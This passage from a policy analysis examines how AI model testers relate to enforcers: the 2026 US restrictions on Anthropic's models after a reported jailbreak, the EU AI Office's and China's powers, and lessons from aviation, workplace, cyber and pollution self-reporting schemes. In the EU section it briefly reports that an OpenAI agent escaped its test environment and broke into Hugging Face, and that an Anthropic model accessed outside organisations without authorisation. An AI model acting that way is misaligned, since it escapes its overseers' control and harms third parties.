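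Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. He based the decision on a BIS evaluation of the risks the models "now presented", and wrote that the department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He did not say which change had persuaded him. CAISI's tests probably mattered, since BIS looks to CAISI to assess models.

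This is one reason to keep testers near enforcers. If nobody in the department had been able to test the safeguards, BIS would have had to choose between Amazon's report and Anthropic's denial. Testers who can tell an enforcer that a problem is small, or that a repair works, help the developer as well as the government.

### Did officials use the test results against Anthropic?

No public evidence shows that the government's tests led to the order. Sacks and Anthropic both trace it to a report from Amazon, which found the jailbreak in a model that was already on sale and did not need the special access that government testers get. A developer that had refused all government testing would have been just as exposed to such a complaint.

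Anthropic's experience shows that taking part in testing does not protect a company from enforcement. Lutnick could restrict the models three days after launch, whatever the testers had concluded and whatever approval Anthropic believed it had.

It is harder to tell what the testers and the enforcers told each other that Friday. An official weighing Amazon's claim would naturally want to know what CAISI had found, and the published terms of the testing agreements would not have stopped CAISI from telling him. Such a conversation could have made the order more or less likely. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick to explain the "technical evaluations and red team reports" behind his decision and name everyone who helped prepare them. Their letter, Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked whether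 officials had held other companies' models to the same standard. A full answer could show whether any of the evidence against a developer came from its own cooperation.

### What Anthropic promised

On the day the controls ended, Anthropic announced four commitments to the US government:

- It will give chosen government partners expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, together with their safeguards, and assign its own technical staff to work with the evaluators.
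- It will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response so that they can test them. It will also show them its reports on malicious users before publication.
- It will set up teams to work on research priorities it shares with the government, and provide a "significant compute allocation" for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

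Some of this continues work Anthropic had been doing for nearly two years, and the company may well have wanted to do all of it anyway. But it made these promises at the end of a negotiation in which the government could keep the company's best product off the market. Lutnick had already mentioned a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" when he partly lifted the restrictions on 26 June.

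Anthropic's promise to report jailbreaks matters most for the conflict between testing and enforcement. In June, officials learned from Amazon about a jailbreak and restricted the model within days. Anthropic has now agreed to tell officials about significant jailbreaks itself, and in its announcement it mentions no promise from them about what they may do with the information.

To make such reports less dangerous to the developer, Anthropic is drafting a scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill and effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily somebody could learn the technique. The method in Amazon's report would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right.

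An agreed scale would give officials a reason to leave a minor jailbreak alone and make it harder for a developer to dismiss a serious one. No such scale existed in June, so Anthropic could call the flaw trivial while Sacks called it a route to a cyberweapon. The plan's weakness is that the companies drafting the scale will have their own products scored on it. A government that doesn't trust them may prefer to write its own.

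### OpenAI's turn

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. The company had been showing the model to the government for about a month, and Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June. A source told Axios that Altman spoke on 24 June to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. The source said officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

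The limited release that followed on 26 June went to around 20 companies. OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the launch, but had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI described the arrangement as a short-term step and objected to making it "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from everyone, including defenders. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

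OpenAI fared better than Anthropic. It lost about two weeks of general sales, received no reported legal order, and never had to withdraw a working product from its customers. Early cooperation may not explain the difference, because Anthropic cooperated before its launch too. OpenAI had also seen what happened to its competitor, and the two companies had very different relations with the administration. Two launches a few weeks apart are not enough to determine which of these factors mattered.

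### Is it licensing?

From 12 to 30 June, Anthropic needed a licence to let foreigners use two of its models, under regulations that exist to require licences. The wider dispute is whether every developer of a leading model now needs the government's permission in practice.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick's words support the idea that these actions amount to a "de facto licensing system". The White House insists that the government does not approve AI releases, yet Lutnick announced that his department had worked to "approve" one. Semafor described his letter of 26 June as the beginning of a regulatory regime that gives the government control over the release of leading models. The phrase "de facto licensing system" comes in large part from one critic, Adam Conner, who wrote both the Center for American Progress article that makes the case and the later Lawfare article with the phrase in its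 title. But the evidence does not depend on him, because within two weeks the government had restricted one company's models by order and limited another's by request, and in both cases it had a say in which customers got access first.

However, Lutnick withdrew the controls instead of extending them to other developers. Mayer Brown notes that BIS may have wanted only to deal with dangerous hacking abilities, without claiming authority over AI models in general. Sacks had pressed for a voluntary order because he thinks licensing helps the biggest companies keep out competitors. Even Conner accepts that a different administration might have restricted Mythos, and that doing so may have been legitimate.

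Calling the arrangement "licensing" may make it sound better than it is. An applicant for an ordinary licence can usually find out the standard and what evidence will satisfy it. The four House members had to ask Lutnick for this information, including who decides whether a model may return. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June order the worst version of a licensing regime, because it was arbitrary and came after customers had started to rely on the model.

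A few days before the letter arrived, Amodei published an essay calling for a power to block models, as long as it relied on outside assessment and had safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Officials did have an outside assessment in June, but it came from one of Anthropic's largest investors, and the government gave the company only a spoken summary of it before acting.

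## What happens where one body holds both powers, as in the EU and China?

Four members of Congress had to write to the commerce secretary to ask which tests his order against Anthropic was based on. Such a question would be less necessary in the European Union, where the European Commission's AI Office both tests models and enforces the rules on them. It is the only body that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The office also handles the codes of practice and guidelines that explain the rules, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

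Few governments give one body both powers. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) looked at twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Almost none of the evaluation bodies they identified had the power to act on their own findings, and only the EU places a binding evaluation duty on the companies that build models.

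### From a question to a recall

A developer can release a model in the EU without the Commission's approval, but it must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models. It must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale harms that such models might cause.

The Commission's mildest power is to request information. The European Commission's official text of *Article 91* lets it demand the documents that the Act requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its purpose, the deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. A company's lawyers may answer for it, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

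The AI Office can next evaluate the model itself, under *Article 92* of the Act. If the purpose is to check whether a developer is complying with the Act, the office can do this only when the developer's answers to its questions were insufficient, which gives developers some reason to answer fully. If the purpose is to investigate a systemic risk, the office can go straight to an evaluation, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

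Under its procedural rules of July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it. This access can match or exceed what the developer's own employees have. The developer may not add technical limits that would seriously hamper the evaluation, and the Commission can require it to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. UK AISI wants the same guarantee about logs but has to persuade each developer to give it.

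Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The Commission can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate", but the article does not mention an evaluation for that step. If a developer offers commitments during talks with the office, the Commission may make them binding and close the matter.

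The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, refuses access, ignores a requested measure or gives misleading information. *Article 101* of the AI Act sets the same maximum for each, so a misleading answer can draw as large a fine as the breach it conceals. The maximum is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which would be €600 million for a company with €20 billion in sales. The Act's higher ceilings of 7% or €35 million, which news reports sometimes give, apply to prohibited uses of AI.

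Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over frontier AI. That seems right for formal powers. The American restriction of Fable 5 was harsher in practice, but the Commerce Department had to stretch an export law to impose it.

### Which powers apply, and which the Commission has used

All four powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's help site for the Act. For a year before that, the model rules bound developers but the Commission could not enforce them.

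The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July, postponed other parts of the Act but left these four powers unchanged. It also gave the AI Office sole charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot, and of AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. For those systems, the office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that will not cooperate. An American developer may keep little of interest in its European offices, but the office can also demand explanations of a chatbot, and its questions could easily extend to the underlying model.

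Some high-risk AI systems need an outside assessment before they can be sold. Under the Omnibus, when the AI Office supervises such a system, it is now also responsible for that assessment. But the Commission must delegate the work to notified bodies, which are independent organisations that governments have approved to check products.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Mätzler had found the office "very cooperative" until then. The requests went to more than thirty developers and covered safety and copyright, according to the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web (*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed to the news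 site Euractiv that this was the first use of the enforcement powers (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

The office titled these letters "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may ignore a simple request but can be fined for a misleading reply. Article 91 gives developers no such option, and they risk a fine if they do not answer.

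Two of the recipients, OpenAI and Anthropic, had already been talking to the AI Office. In the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model got unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the office documents, but it judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, as Euronews reported in October (Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026)). It isn't clear whether these requests were new or part of the August round.

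Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all. One likely reason is that the Act regulates models on the EU market, while the OpenAI agent, at least, was still in a test. If the Act does not apply to a model until it is on the market, the Commission's powers of access are weakest before deployment, when testers would most like to use them.

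Asked about the OpenAI incidents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier also threatened stronger measures, saying that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December the Commission had announced no compulsory evaluation, recall or fine under the model rules. There is therefore some experience of how the EU questions developers, but none yet of what happens to a developer whose model fails a test.

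The office says it prefers "technical compliance dialogues", in which developers explain how they assess and reduce risks, and keeps its formal powers for when a dialogue is not enough. This is sensible for both sides, though OpenAI and Anthropic found that volunteering information can lead to a legal demand for more. The incidents were serious and already public, so asking for more information was part of the office's job.

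### What restrains the office

The most obvious protection, confidentiality, is probably the least relevant here. Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets and source code (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 78 Confidentiality*). The Commission may share confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have agreed to protect it (*Article 78*). Like the confidentiality clauses in testing agreements, these rules don't keep test results from the enforcers, and the procedural rules preserve the Commission's right to use "information necessary to prove an infringement".

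The Omnibus contains two restrictions on how information may be used. Under the first, information that the AI Office collects about AI systems under its new powers may be used "only for the purpose of this Regulation". Testing and fining are both purposes of the Act, so this blocks only uses outside it. The second restriction, in the preamble, is more useful. Officials may use information gathered under the AI Act to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. A developer that also runs a large platform can therefore show the AI Office a fault without automatically supplying evidence for a second investigation, though a preamble gives weaker protection than an article.

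The time limit on fines gives the developer little protection either. The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine, but a request for information, a request for access to a model, or an invitation to a "structured dialogue" restarts that period. The outer limit is ten years, excluding time spent in court, so a frank conversation about a 2026 model could still matter in 2036.

Procedure gives developers more protection. Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer can then see the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets removed, and named outside lawyers and experts can usually see the whole file under strict terms. Anthropic, by contrast, had a few phone calls and a letter that took effect at once.

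The Commission can act faster in an emergency. Its July rules allow it to impose interim measures before it opens proceedings, including an order keeping a model off the market. It needs only an initial finding that the developer broke the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. This is the nearest European equivalent of Lutnick's letter, but the Commission has to identify a breach of a law written for AI.

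A developer might well challenge such an order. The Commission adopted these rules under two provisions of the Act, one on how to run evaluations and the other on procedural safeguards for fines. Taking a product off the market without a hearing does not seem to be a safeguard. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it request a withdrawal, and that the July rules only set the timing.

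The Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase a fine under the Act, and the risk of an increase should discourage weak appeals. The Act gives the court this "unlimited jurisdiction" only over fines. If a developer contests a recall, the judges would decide whether the Commission acted lawfully, but would not replace its view of how dangerous the model is with their own.

The Commission can also partly separate the test from the penalty by appointing independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with any developer, and whether they had contracts with one in the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert who fails the criteria. But the Commission chooses the experts, decides whether to remove them, and can run the test without them.

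Companies that signed the code of practice get somewhat gentler treatment. The code, published in July 2025, describes ways to meet the Act's duties, and the Commission says that most of the relevant developers have signed. CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect* reports that Meta refused, arguing that the rules stifle innovation. Signatories can rely on a code that the Commission has judged adequate, and the Commission must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. But the Omnibus's preamble states that signing creates no presumption that a company has obeyed the law. The office can also check signatories against the promises they made by signing.

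### Sandboxes

The AI Act comes closest to a safe harbour in its regulatory sandboxes. In a sandbox, a company develops and tests an AI system for a limited time before release, following a plan agreed with the authority. It can run supervised trials in real conditions with real users. Under Article 57(12), authorities may not impose administrative fines on a participant for breaches of the Act if it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith (Prighter, a compliance firm, reproduces the text). If authorities responsible for other laws also took part and gave guidance, the protection extends to those laws.

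The protection from fines does not extend to victims' claims. Participants remain liable for damage the trial causes to others, according to Blue Note Logic's copy of the same paragraph, and EU product liability law is one route to compensation. The bargain is sensible, because a regulator that waives its own right to fine should not also waive an injured person's right to compensation.

A sandbox would be less useful than it seems for the developer in the earlier example, which has just found a jailbreak two weeks before launch. The sandbox protects the developer from fines, but the authority can still suspend a trial it finds too risky. The company may not care much about avoiding a fine if it could still lose its launch date.

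Sandboxes also serve a different kind of company. Each EU country must have one running by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter VI*). The Omnibus allows but does not require the AI Office to open one at EU level (ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*). Small and medium-sized firms would have priority in the EU-level sandbox. It would accept AI systems built on a company's own model, so a large developer could perhaps bring in a new chatbot. However, the text is unclear on whether the promise of no fines would also cover the developer's separate duties for the underlying model.

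### Six decades of competition cases

The Commission already combines investigation and punishment in EU competition law, which it has enforced since 1962. It demands documents, searches offices, decides whether companies have formed a cartel or abused their market power, and fines them up to 10% of turnover. Companies have challenged nearly every step in court, so there is a long record of what restrains such a body.

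Companies have to cooperate with the Commission even while they contest its case against them. The Commission can raise a fine by 10% to 30% if a company obstructs it, according to a client guide from the law firm Orrick (2024). It raised one industrial bag maker's fine by 10%, or €10.5 million, because an employee had destroyed a single document, even though the company later produced a copy.

The most important limit on forced disclosure comes from a 1989 judgment, *Orkem v Commission*. The Commission suspected Orkem, a French chemicals company, of fixing the price of plastics, and ordered it to answer questions. The Court of Justice held that a company must hand over documents and answer questions of fact, even if the answers help to prove the case against it. But the Commission may not force a company to admit the infringement, because proving that is the Commission's job. The judges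 let the Commission ask about meetings between producers and who attended them, but struck out questions that would have required Orkem to admit joining a price-fixing agreement.

The same principle presumably applies to the AI Act, though no court has yet said so. The Commission could ask a developer when its engineers found a jailbreak, but could not make it admit that it failed to reduce a systemic risk. This protects developers little, because nearly everything they would want to withhold is a fact or a document, such as test results, internal messages, or the list of prompts that got past the safeguards. The model is also evidence, and once the Commission has the weights, it can find the fault without an admission from the company.

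Another 1989 judgment, *Dow Benelux*, set a use restriction. The Commission may use what it finds in an inspection only for the purposes it stated when ordering the inspection. But if its officials come across signs of a different offence, they can open a new investigation and ask for the same documents again. A restriction of this kind would slow an enforcer who learned of a flaw from a test, but it wouldn't stop one determined to act.

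Lawyers for fined companies have long objected that the Commission is prosecutor and judge in the same case. Wouter Wils, a competition lawyer and long-serving Commission official, described three ways this could distort decisions. Officials who suspect a company may notice mainly the evidence that fits their suspicion. They will not want to close a case with nothing to show after years of work. They may also want the public to see that they are active. All three can affect officials who act in good faith. An evaluator at the AI Office who has spent two months breaking a model's safeguards is likely to feel that the result deserves a response.

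The usual reply is that a court can correct any mistake. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this argument in 2011 in *Menarini v Italy*, where Italy's competition authority had fined a drug company €6 million. The judges held that an administrative body may impose such a penalty if an independent court can later review the whole decision, including the facts. The EU's own Court of Justice took a similar view of the Commission's powers later that year.

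Court review works well for fines, as long as the company can wait. In 2009 the Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion for abusing its dominance in computer chips. A lower EU court annulled the fine in 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld that result in 2024, fifteen years after the original decision. A fine can be repaid with interest, but a leading AI model is out of date within months, so a judgment that the Commission should not have withdrawn it would be of little use by the time it arrived. A judge can suspend a decision while a case is pending, but only if the company shows urgency and serious harm that money could not repair. For a developer facing a recall, the ruling on suspension would probably matter more than the final judgment.

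Competition law also lets the first member of a cartel to report it escape the fine entirely, and many cases have begun with such a report. The AI Act has no equivalent for a developer that reports a fault in its own model, although the Commission could ask for less if the developer cooperates.

### China's filing system

Unlike the EU, China requires a test before release. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file its service with the regulator before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. In practice that includes nearly every general chatbot. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which also polices the internet, runs the system through its provincial offices and is the main enforcer of the rules.

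The company does much of the testing itself or hires someone to do it. China's cybersecurity standards committee published the method in 2024, and a similar national standard followed in 2025. The 2024 version lists 31 risks, from undermining state power to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. The company must draw at least 1,000 test questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

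The company sends its results to the provincial office, which runs its own tests before the national regulator decides. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials asked models from ByteDance, Alibaba and smaller firms long lists of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. The officials also looked at training data and safety procedures. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process.

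A service that fails cannot launch, but the company can fix it and try again. An employee of a Hangzhou company told the Financial Times that the company's model failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear. Staff asked people at other companies what to change and made some guesses, and the model passed months later. So even when the pass marks are published, a developer may not learn what the testers objected to.

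The regulator mainly punishes those who skip the assessment or break the rules afterwards. It can issue warnings, order corrections, suspend a service, and apply the heavier penalties in China's cybersecurity and data laws. Local offices in Chongqing, for example, have ordered small operators to suspend AI services that had not gone through the assessment. Officials who inspect a service must keep trade secrets confidential, but the measures do not stop them from using what they learn to punish the company. No developer is publicly known to have challenged a refusal in court.

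China's experience is only a partial guide to the conflict that worries American and British testers, because its tests mostly measure whether a chatbot says forbidden things. Officials can check that by typing in questions, so they don't need the developer's own record of what went wrong or a version of the model without safeguards. A regulator would depend most on the developer's candour when testing for dangers such as malicious software and biological weapons. The 2024 standard advises companies to watch for these dangers but sets no test for them.

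## Do developers hide more from a tester whose government can punish them?

Testers who check a model for hacking skills or weak safeguards get much of their help from the developer's engineers, who have worked with the model for months and know its weaknesses. Nobody has measured whether those engineers tell testers less when the testers' government can punish their company. Evidence from other industries suggests that the fear of getting caught makes companies more open, as long as admitting a problem leaves them better off than hiding it.

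### When hiding a flaw is cheaper

A developer that knows of a flaw can disclose it or hide it. If it cares only about money, it gains by disclosing when:

cost of disclosing < chance of discovery × penalty on discovery

In a hypothetical case, telling the testers about a flaw would delay the launch and cost the developer $50 million. If the developer says nothing, there is a 20% chance that somebody discovers the flaw and the government imposes a $200 million penalty. Hiding the flaw therefore costs $40 million on average, which is $10 million less than disclosing it.

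The government could promise to check repairs within days, which would shorten the launch delay. If that cuts the cost of disclosing to $30 million, disclosing becomes cheaper for the developer than hiding. The government could also look harder for flaws. At a 30% chance of discovery, hiding costs $60 million on average, which is more than the full $50 million cost of disclosing.

| Situation | Cost of disclosing | Average cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
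|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $50 million | 20% × $200 million = $40 million | Hide |
| Officials promise a faster review | $30 million | $40 million | Disclose |
| Chance of discovery rises to 30% | $50 million | 30% × $200 million = $60 million | Disclose |
| Officials may also punish a disclosed flaw | $50 million + 10% × $200 million = $70 million | $40 million | Hide |

In the last row, the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that enforcers will hear about the flaw it disclosed and impose the full penalty anyway. If the developer trusted a use restriction, this extra $20 million would disappear, but the delay would still cost $50 million, so hiding the flaw would still be cheaper. A developer that mainly fears losing its launch date needs a promise about timing as well as punishment.

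The faster review gives the developer slightly less reason to prevent flaws, while the harder search gives it more. A flaw costs the developer $40 million at the start, $30 million with the faster review, and $50 million with the harder search.

Harvard law professors Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell set out the theory of self-reporting in their 1994 paper *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. They proposed charging people who confess about what they would pay on average if they kept quiet, or very slightly less. People then have the same reason to obey the law as before, and the government saves the expense of investigating those who have confessed. In the example, the right charge is just under $40 million. With AI, the government controls only part of what a developer loses by confessing, because an official can waive a fine but can't stop a competitor from launching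 first.

The formula leaves out several things that favour disclosure, including lawsuits from victims, the developer's reputation, and employees who don't want to release something dangerous. It also treats the chance of discovery as a known number, though a developer can only guess it.

The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models probably gave developers more reason both to disclose flaws and to hide them. They showed that the penalty for a flaw could be very large, which makes hiding one riskier. They also showed that officials might act within days of hearing about a jailbreak, which makes disclosure more damaging to the developer. This reasoning doesn't show which effect was bigger.

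### Quieter ways to hold back

Knowingly lying to federal officials is a crime in the United States, so a sensible developer will avoid it. But the developer can still withhold information from testers in less risky ways.

A developer can also avoid looking for flaws. Suppose the government would fine it $100 million for a flaw the developer didn't know about, half the penalty for one it hid. At a 20% chance of discovery, not knowing costs the developer $20 million on average, less than either hiding or disclosing the flaw in the example. Not looking may also be the worst outcome for the public, because a developer that hides a flaw can still quietly fix it. Developers have commercial reasons to test their models, so they are unlikely to stop testing altogether. They are more likely to skip a particular test, such as an extra round of attacks on the safeguards in the last week before launch.

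A developer can also give testers a narrower version of the model, or less time with it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, says that developers can "substantially influence the timing, scope, and publication" of any assessment that uses non-public information.

Developers can limit what testers see even in an investigation they have agreed to host. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There is no sign that fear of officials explains these limits. A developer protecting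 trade secrets or saving engineers' time would set the same ones, so testers will rarely be able to tell whether fear is the reason.

The developer's staff can also put less in writing. They can discuss a bad result by phone, or copy in a lawyer so that the company can later claim legal privilege over the messages. Current and former Meta employees told Congress in 2025 that, after a colleague leaked internal studies in 2021, the company encouraged researchers to involve lawyers in sensitive work and to avoid describing findings as illegal or non-compliant. Meta denied suppressing research. If AI developers behave this way, testers lose a record of what went wrong, and so do the company's own engineers, who need it to learn from failures.

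### Pilots report to NASA

In December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

In April 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and can suspend pilots' licences, launched a programme for reporting unsafe conditions. According to NASA (2001), the FAA "quickly recognized" that its enforcement role would discourage people from using the programme. It asked NASA to take over because NASA did aviation research but had no power to punish anybody. NASA started running the Aviation Safety Reporting System on 15 April 1976.

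Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and flies at the wrong altitude. She sends NASA a report, and analysts there remove the names, study what happened and pass on any safety lesson. The FAA may not ask NASA who was involved, and NASA may not tell it. The FAA also may not use the report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action. Accidents and crimes are exceptions, according to the federal regulation reprinted in *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, a guide from the flight school Angle of Attack.

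The FAA may still learn about the mistake from radar or an air traffic controller. It can then find that the pilot broke a rule, but it normally imposes no penalty if she reported the incident within 10 days and the mistake was not deliberate. A pilot who files a report is therefore safer from punishment than one who says nothing, as the disclosure formula requires.

Pilots have used the system heavily. Reports rose from about 3,000 a year to 32,000 by 1997, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). In February 2001 alone, NASA received 3,065, of which 2,217 came from airline and air-taxi pilots. Aero Crew News' *Searching for Safety in the Airline Industry Part Two* puts the total above 1.5 million. The system is still running under the terms in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), which the agency lists as active.

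This is strong evidence that people will report their own mistakes in large numbers to a body that can't punish them. It is weaker evidence that NASA's independence was the reason, because pilots also get relief from penalties. The FAA ran the programme itself for only about a year, which is too short for a good comparison with NASA.

AI developers could not expect the same anonymity as pilots. Thousands of pilots make similar mistakes, so a report without a name could have come from any of them. Only a few companies build the leading models, and a detailed description of a jailbreak would often reveal whose model it worked on. Officials who want a jailbreak fixed also need to know which model has the problem, whereas the FAA can redraw a confusing chart without knowing who misread it. The ban on using reports for enforcement would be easier to copy than the anonymity.

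### Safety advice that stays secret while the employer fixes the hazard

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects American workplaces and fines employers. It also pays for most of a free advisory service run by state agencies and universities. Their consultants look for hazards and suggest repairs, but issue no fines. They make about 20,000 visits a year, mostly to small firms. Congress wrote the service into law in 1998, and the regulation behind it still applies.

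The regulation keeps the consultants' files, and the names of the employers who asked for help, away from OSHA's inspectors. OSHA also puts off routine inspections while a consultant's visit is in progress, though it will still investigate a death or a worker's complaint. If an inspector comes later, the employer generally doesn't have to hand over the consultant's report.

In return, the employer agrees to fix any serious hazard by a deadline. If it doesn't, the consultants must tell the enforcement authority. If workers are in imminent danger, the employer must protect them immediately or the consultants will report it at once. The employer knows these rules before it invites the consultants in, so it can predict when asking for help might lead to punishment.

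A developer might accept similar terms for a jailbreak it could fix in a week, but would find them less attractive for a flaw with no known repair. An employer can fix a dangerous saw by putting a guard on it, whereas even Anthropic's new classifier, built for one specific technique, let through a small share of attempts. If testers had to report every weakness that a developer couldn't fully remove, they would report nearly all of them.

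A visit also offers less to an AI developer than to a small workshop. The workshop may not know which of its chemicals are dangerous, so the advice is valuable. OpenAI and Anthropic know more about their models than the government does, except perhaps about weapons and classified threats, so they have less reason to ask for a visit.

### Cyber reports that regulators may not use

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires companies that run essential services, such as power and water, to tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency about a major incident within 72 hours and about a ransom payment within 24. But the act also limits what the government can do with these reports.

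Federal, state and local governments may not regulate or punish a company using information they obtained solely through such a report. This ban doesn't apply to a regulator that lets companies meet its own reporting rules by filing with the cybersecurity agency. Nobody can use the report as evidence in court, and Congress gave the same protection to drafts and other documents that a company creates only to prepare the report. The public can't get the report through a freedom of information request.

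A company that doesn't report is treated much worse. The agency can ask the company for information, then subpoena it, and may pass whatever it obtains by subpoena to regulators or prosecutors. The same law thus makes disclosure less risky for companies, so Congress gave them two reasons to report.

The word "solely" limits the protection. If a regulator learns about the same incident from a customer or a newspaper, it can investigate as usual. This seems fair, because otherwise a company could make itself immune by reporting an incident. But it means a company can never be sure its report is harmless, since an official who has read it may know where else to look.

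The law offers useful ideas but little evidence of how companies respond, because the duty to report starts only after the agency issues a final rule. The agency proposed one in April 2024, missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and then aimed for May 2026. Legal protections can also lapse if Congress does not renew them, as the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 did for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025.

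### Factories that disclosed more after enforcement

The best evidence that enforcement can encourage disclosure comes from American pollution law. Under the Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, a company that finds its own violation can report it in exchange for a lower penalty. The company must report it in writing within 21 days of discovery, before the government would have found it anyway, and must cooperate with the agency. If the company meets all the policy's conditions, the EPA waives the part of the fine that reflects the violation's seriousness, but it can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the law.

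Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, built a database on the policy to see which facilities disclosed violations. Those that had recently faced one of several kinds of enforcement were more likely to do so. Stretesky and Gabriel (2005) had similarly found that companies in industries and regions with many inspections were more likely to report their own breaches of the Clean Air Act.

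Inspectors tend to visit companies they suspect, and those companies may have more to disclose. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but not eliminate it. Still, the result counts against the view that companies always disclose less when an enforcer inspects them.

But Short and Toffel also found that facilities disclosed more when they had immunity from prosecution for the violations they reported. That part of the result supports protecting disclosures. It also fits the formula, since inspections make staying silent riskier and immunity reduces the risk of disclosing.

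The agency also seems to have treated disclosers well afterwards. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that regulators shifted their attention away from facilities that had reported violations. Those facilities later complied better and improved their environmental performance, so the regulators' trust appears justified. In the theoretical model in *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (Stafford, 2008), the promise of gentler treatment in future leads companies to check for violations more often, fix more of them and report more of those they committed by accident.

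Legal protection does not always have an effect, however. In the late 1990s, the National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed environmental staff at 988 factories in more than 30 states. Some of the states had laws that kept companies' internal audits secret or gave immunity for the violations they revealed, while others had milder policies or no protection. Neither the laws nor the policies seemed to affect how much auditing the factories did. Similar protection may therefore not get AI developers to look for flaws, though the survey asked about auditing and not about what the factories reported.

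Too much protection can do harm. Guerrero and Innes compared toxic pollution across industries and states from 1989 to 2003. Pollution tended to fall where states kept audits private or gave limited immunity, which they attribute to more self-auditing. It rose where states gave sweeping immunity, because companies had less reason to prevent pollution. Likewise, a developer that could escape every consequence by reporting a jailbreak might spend less on finding it before the model went on sale.

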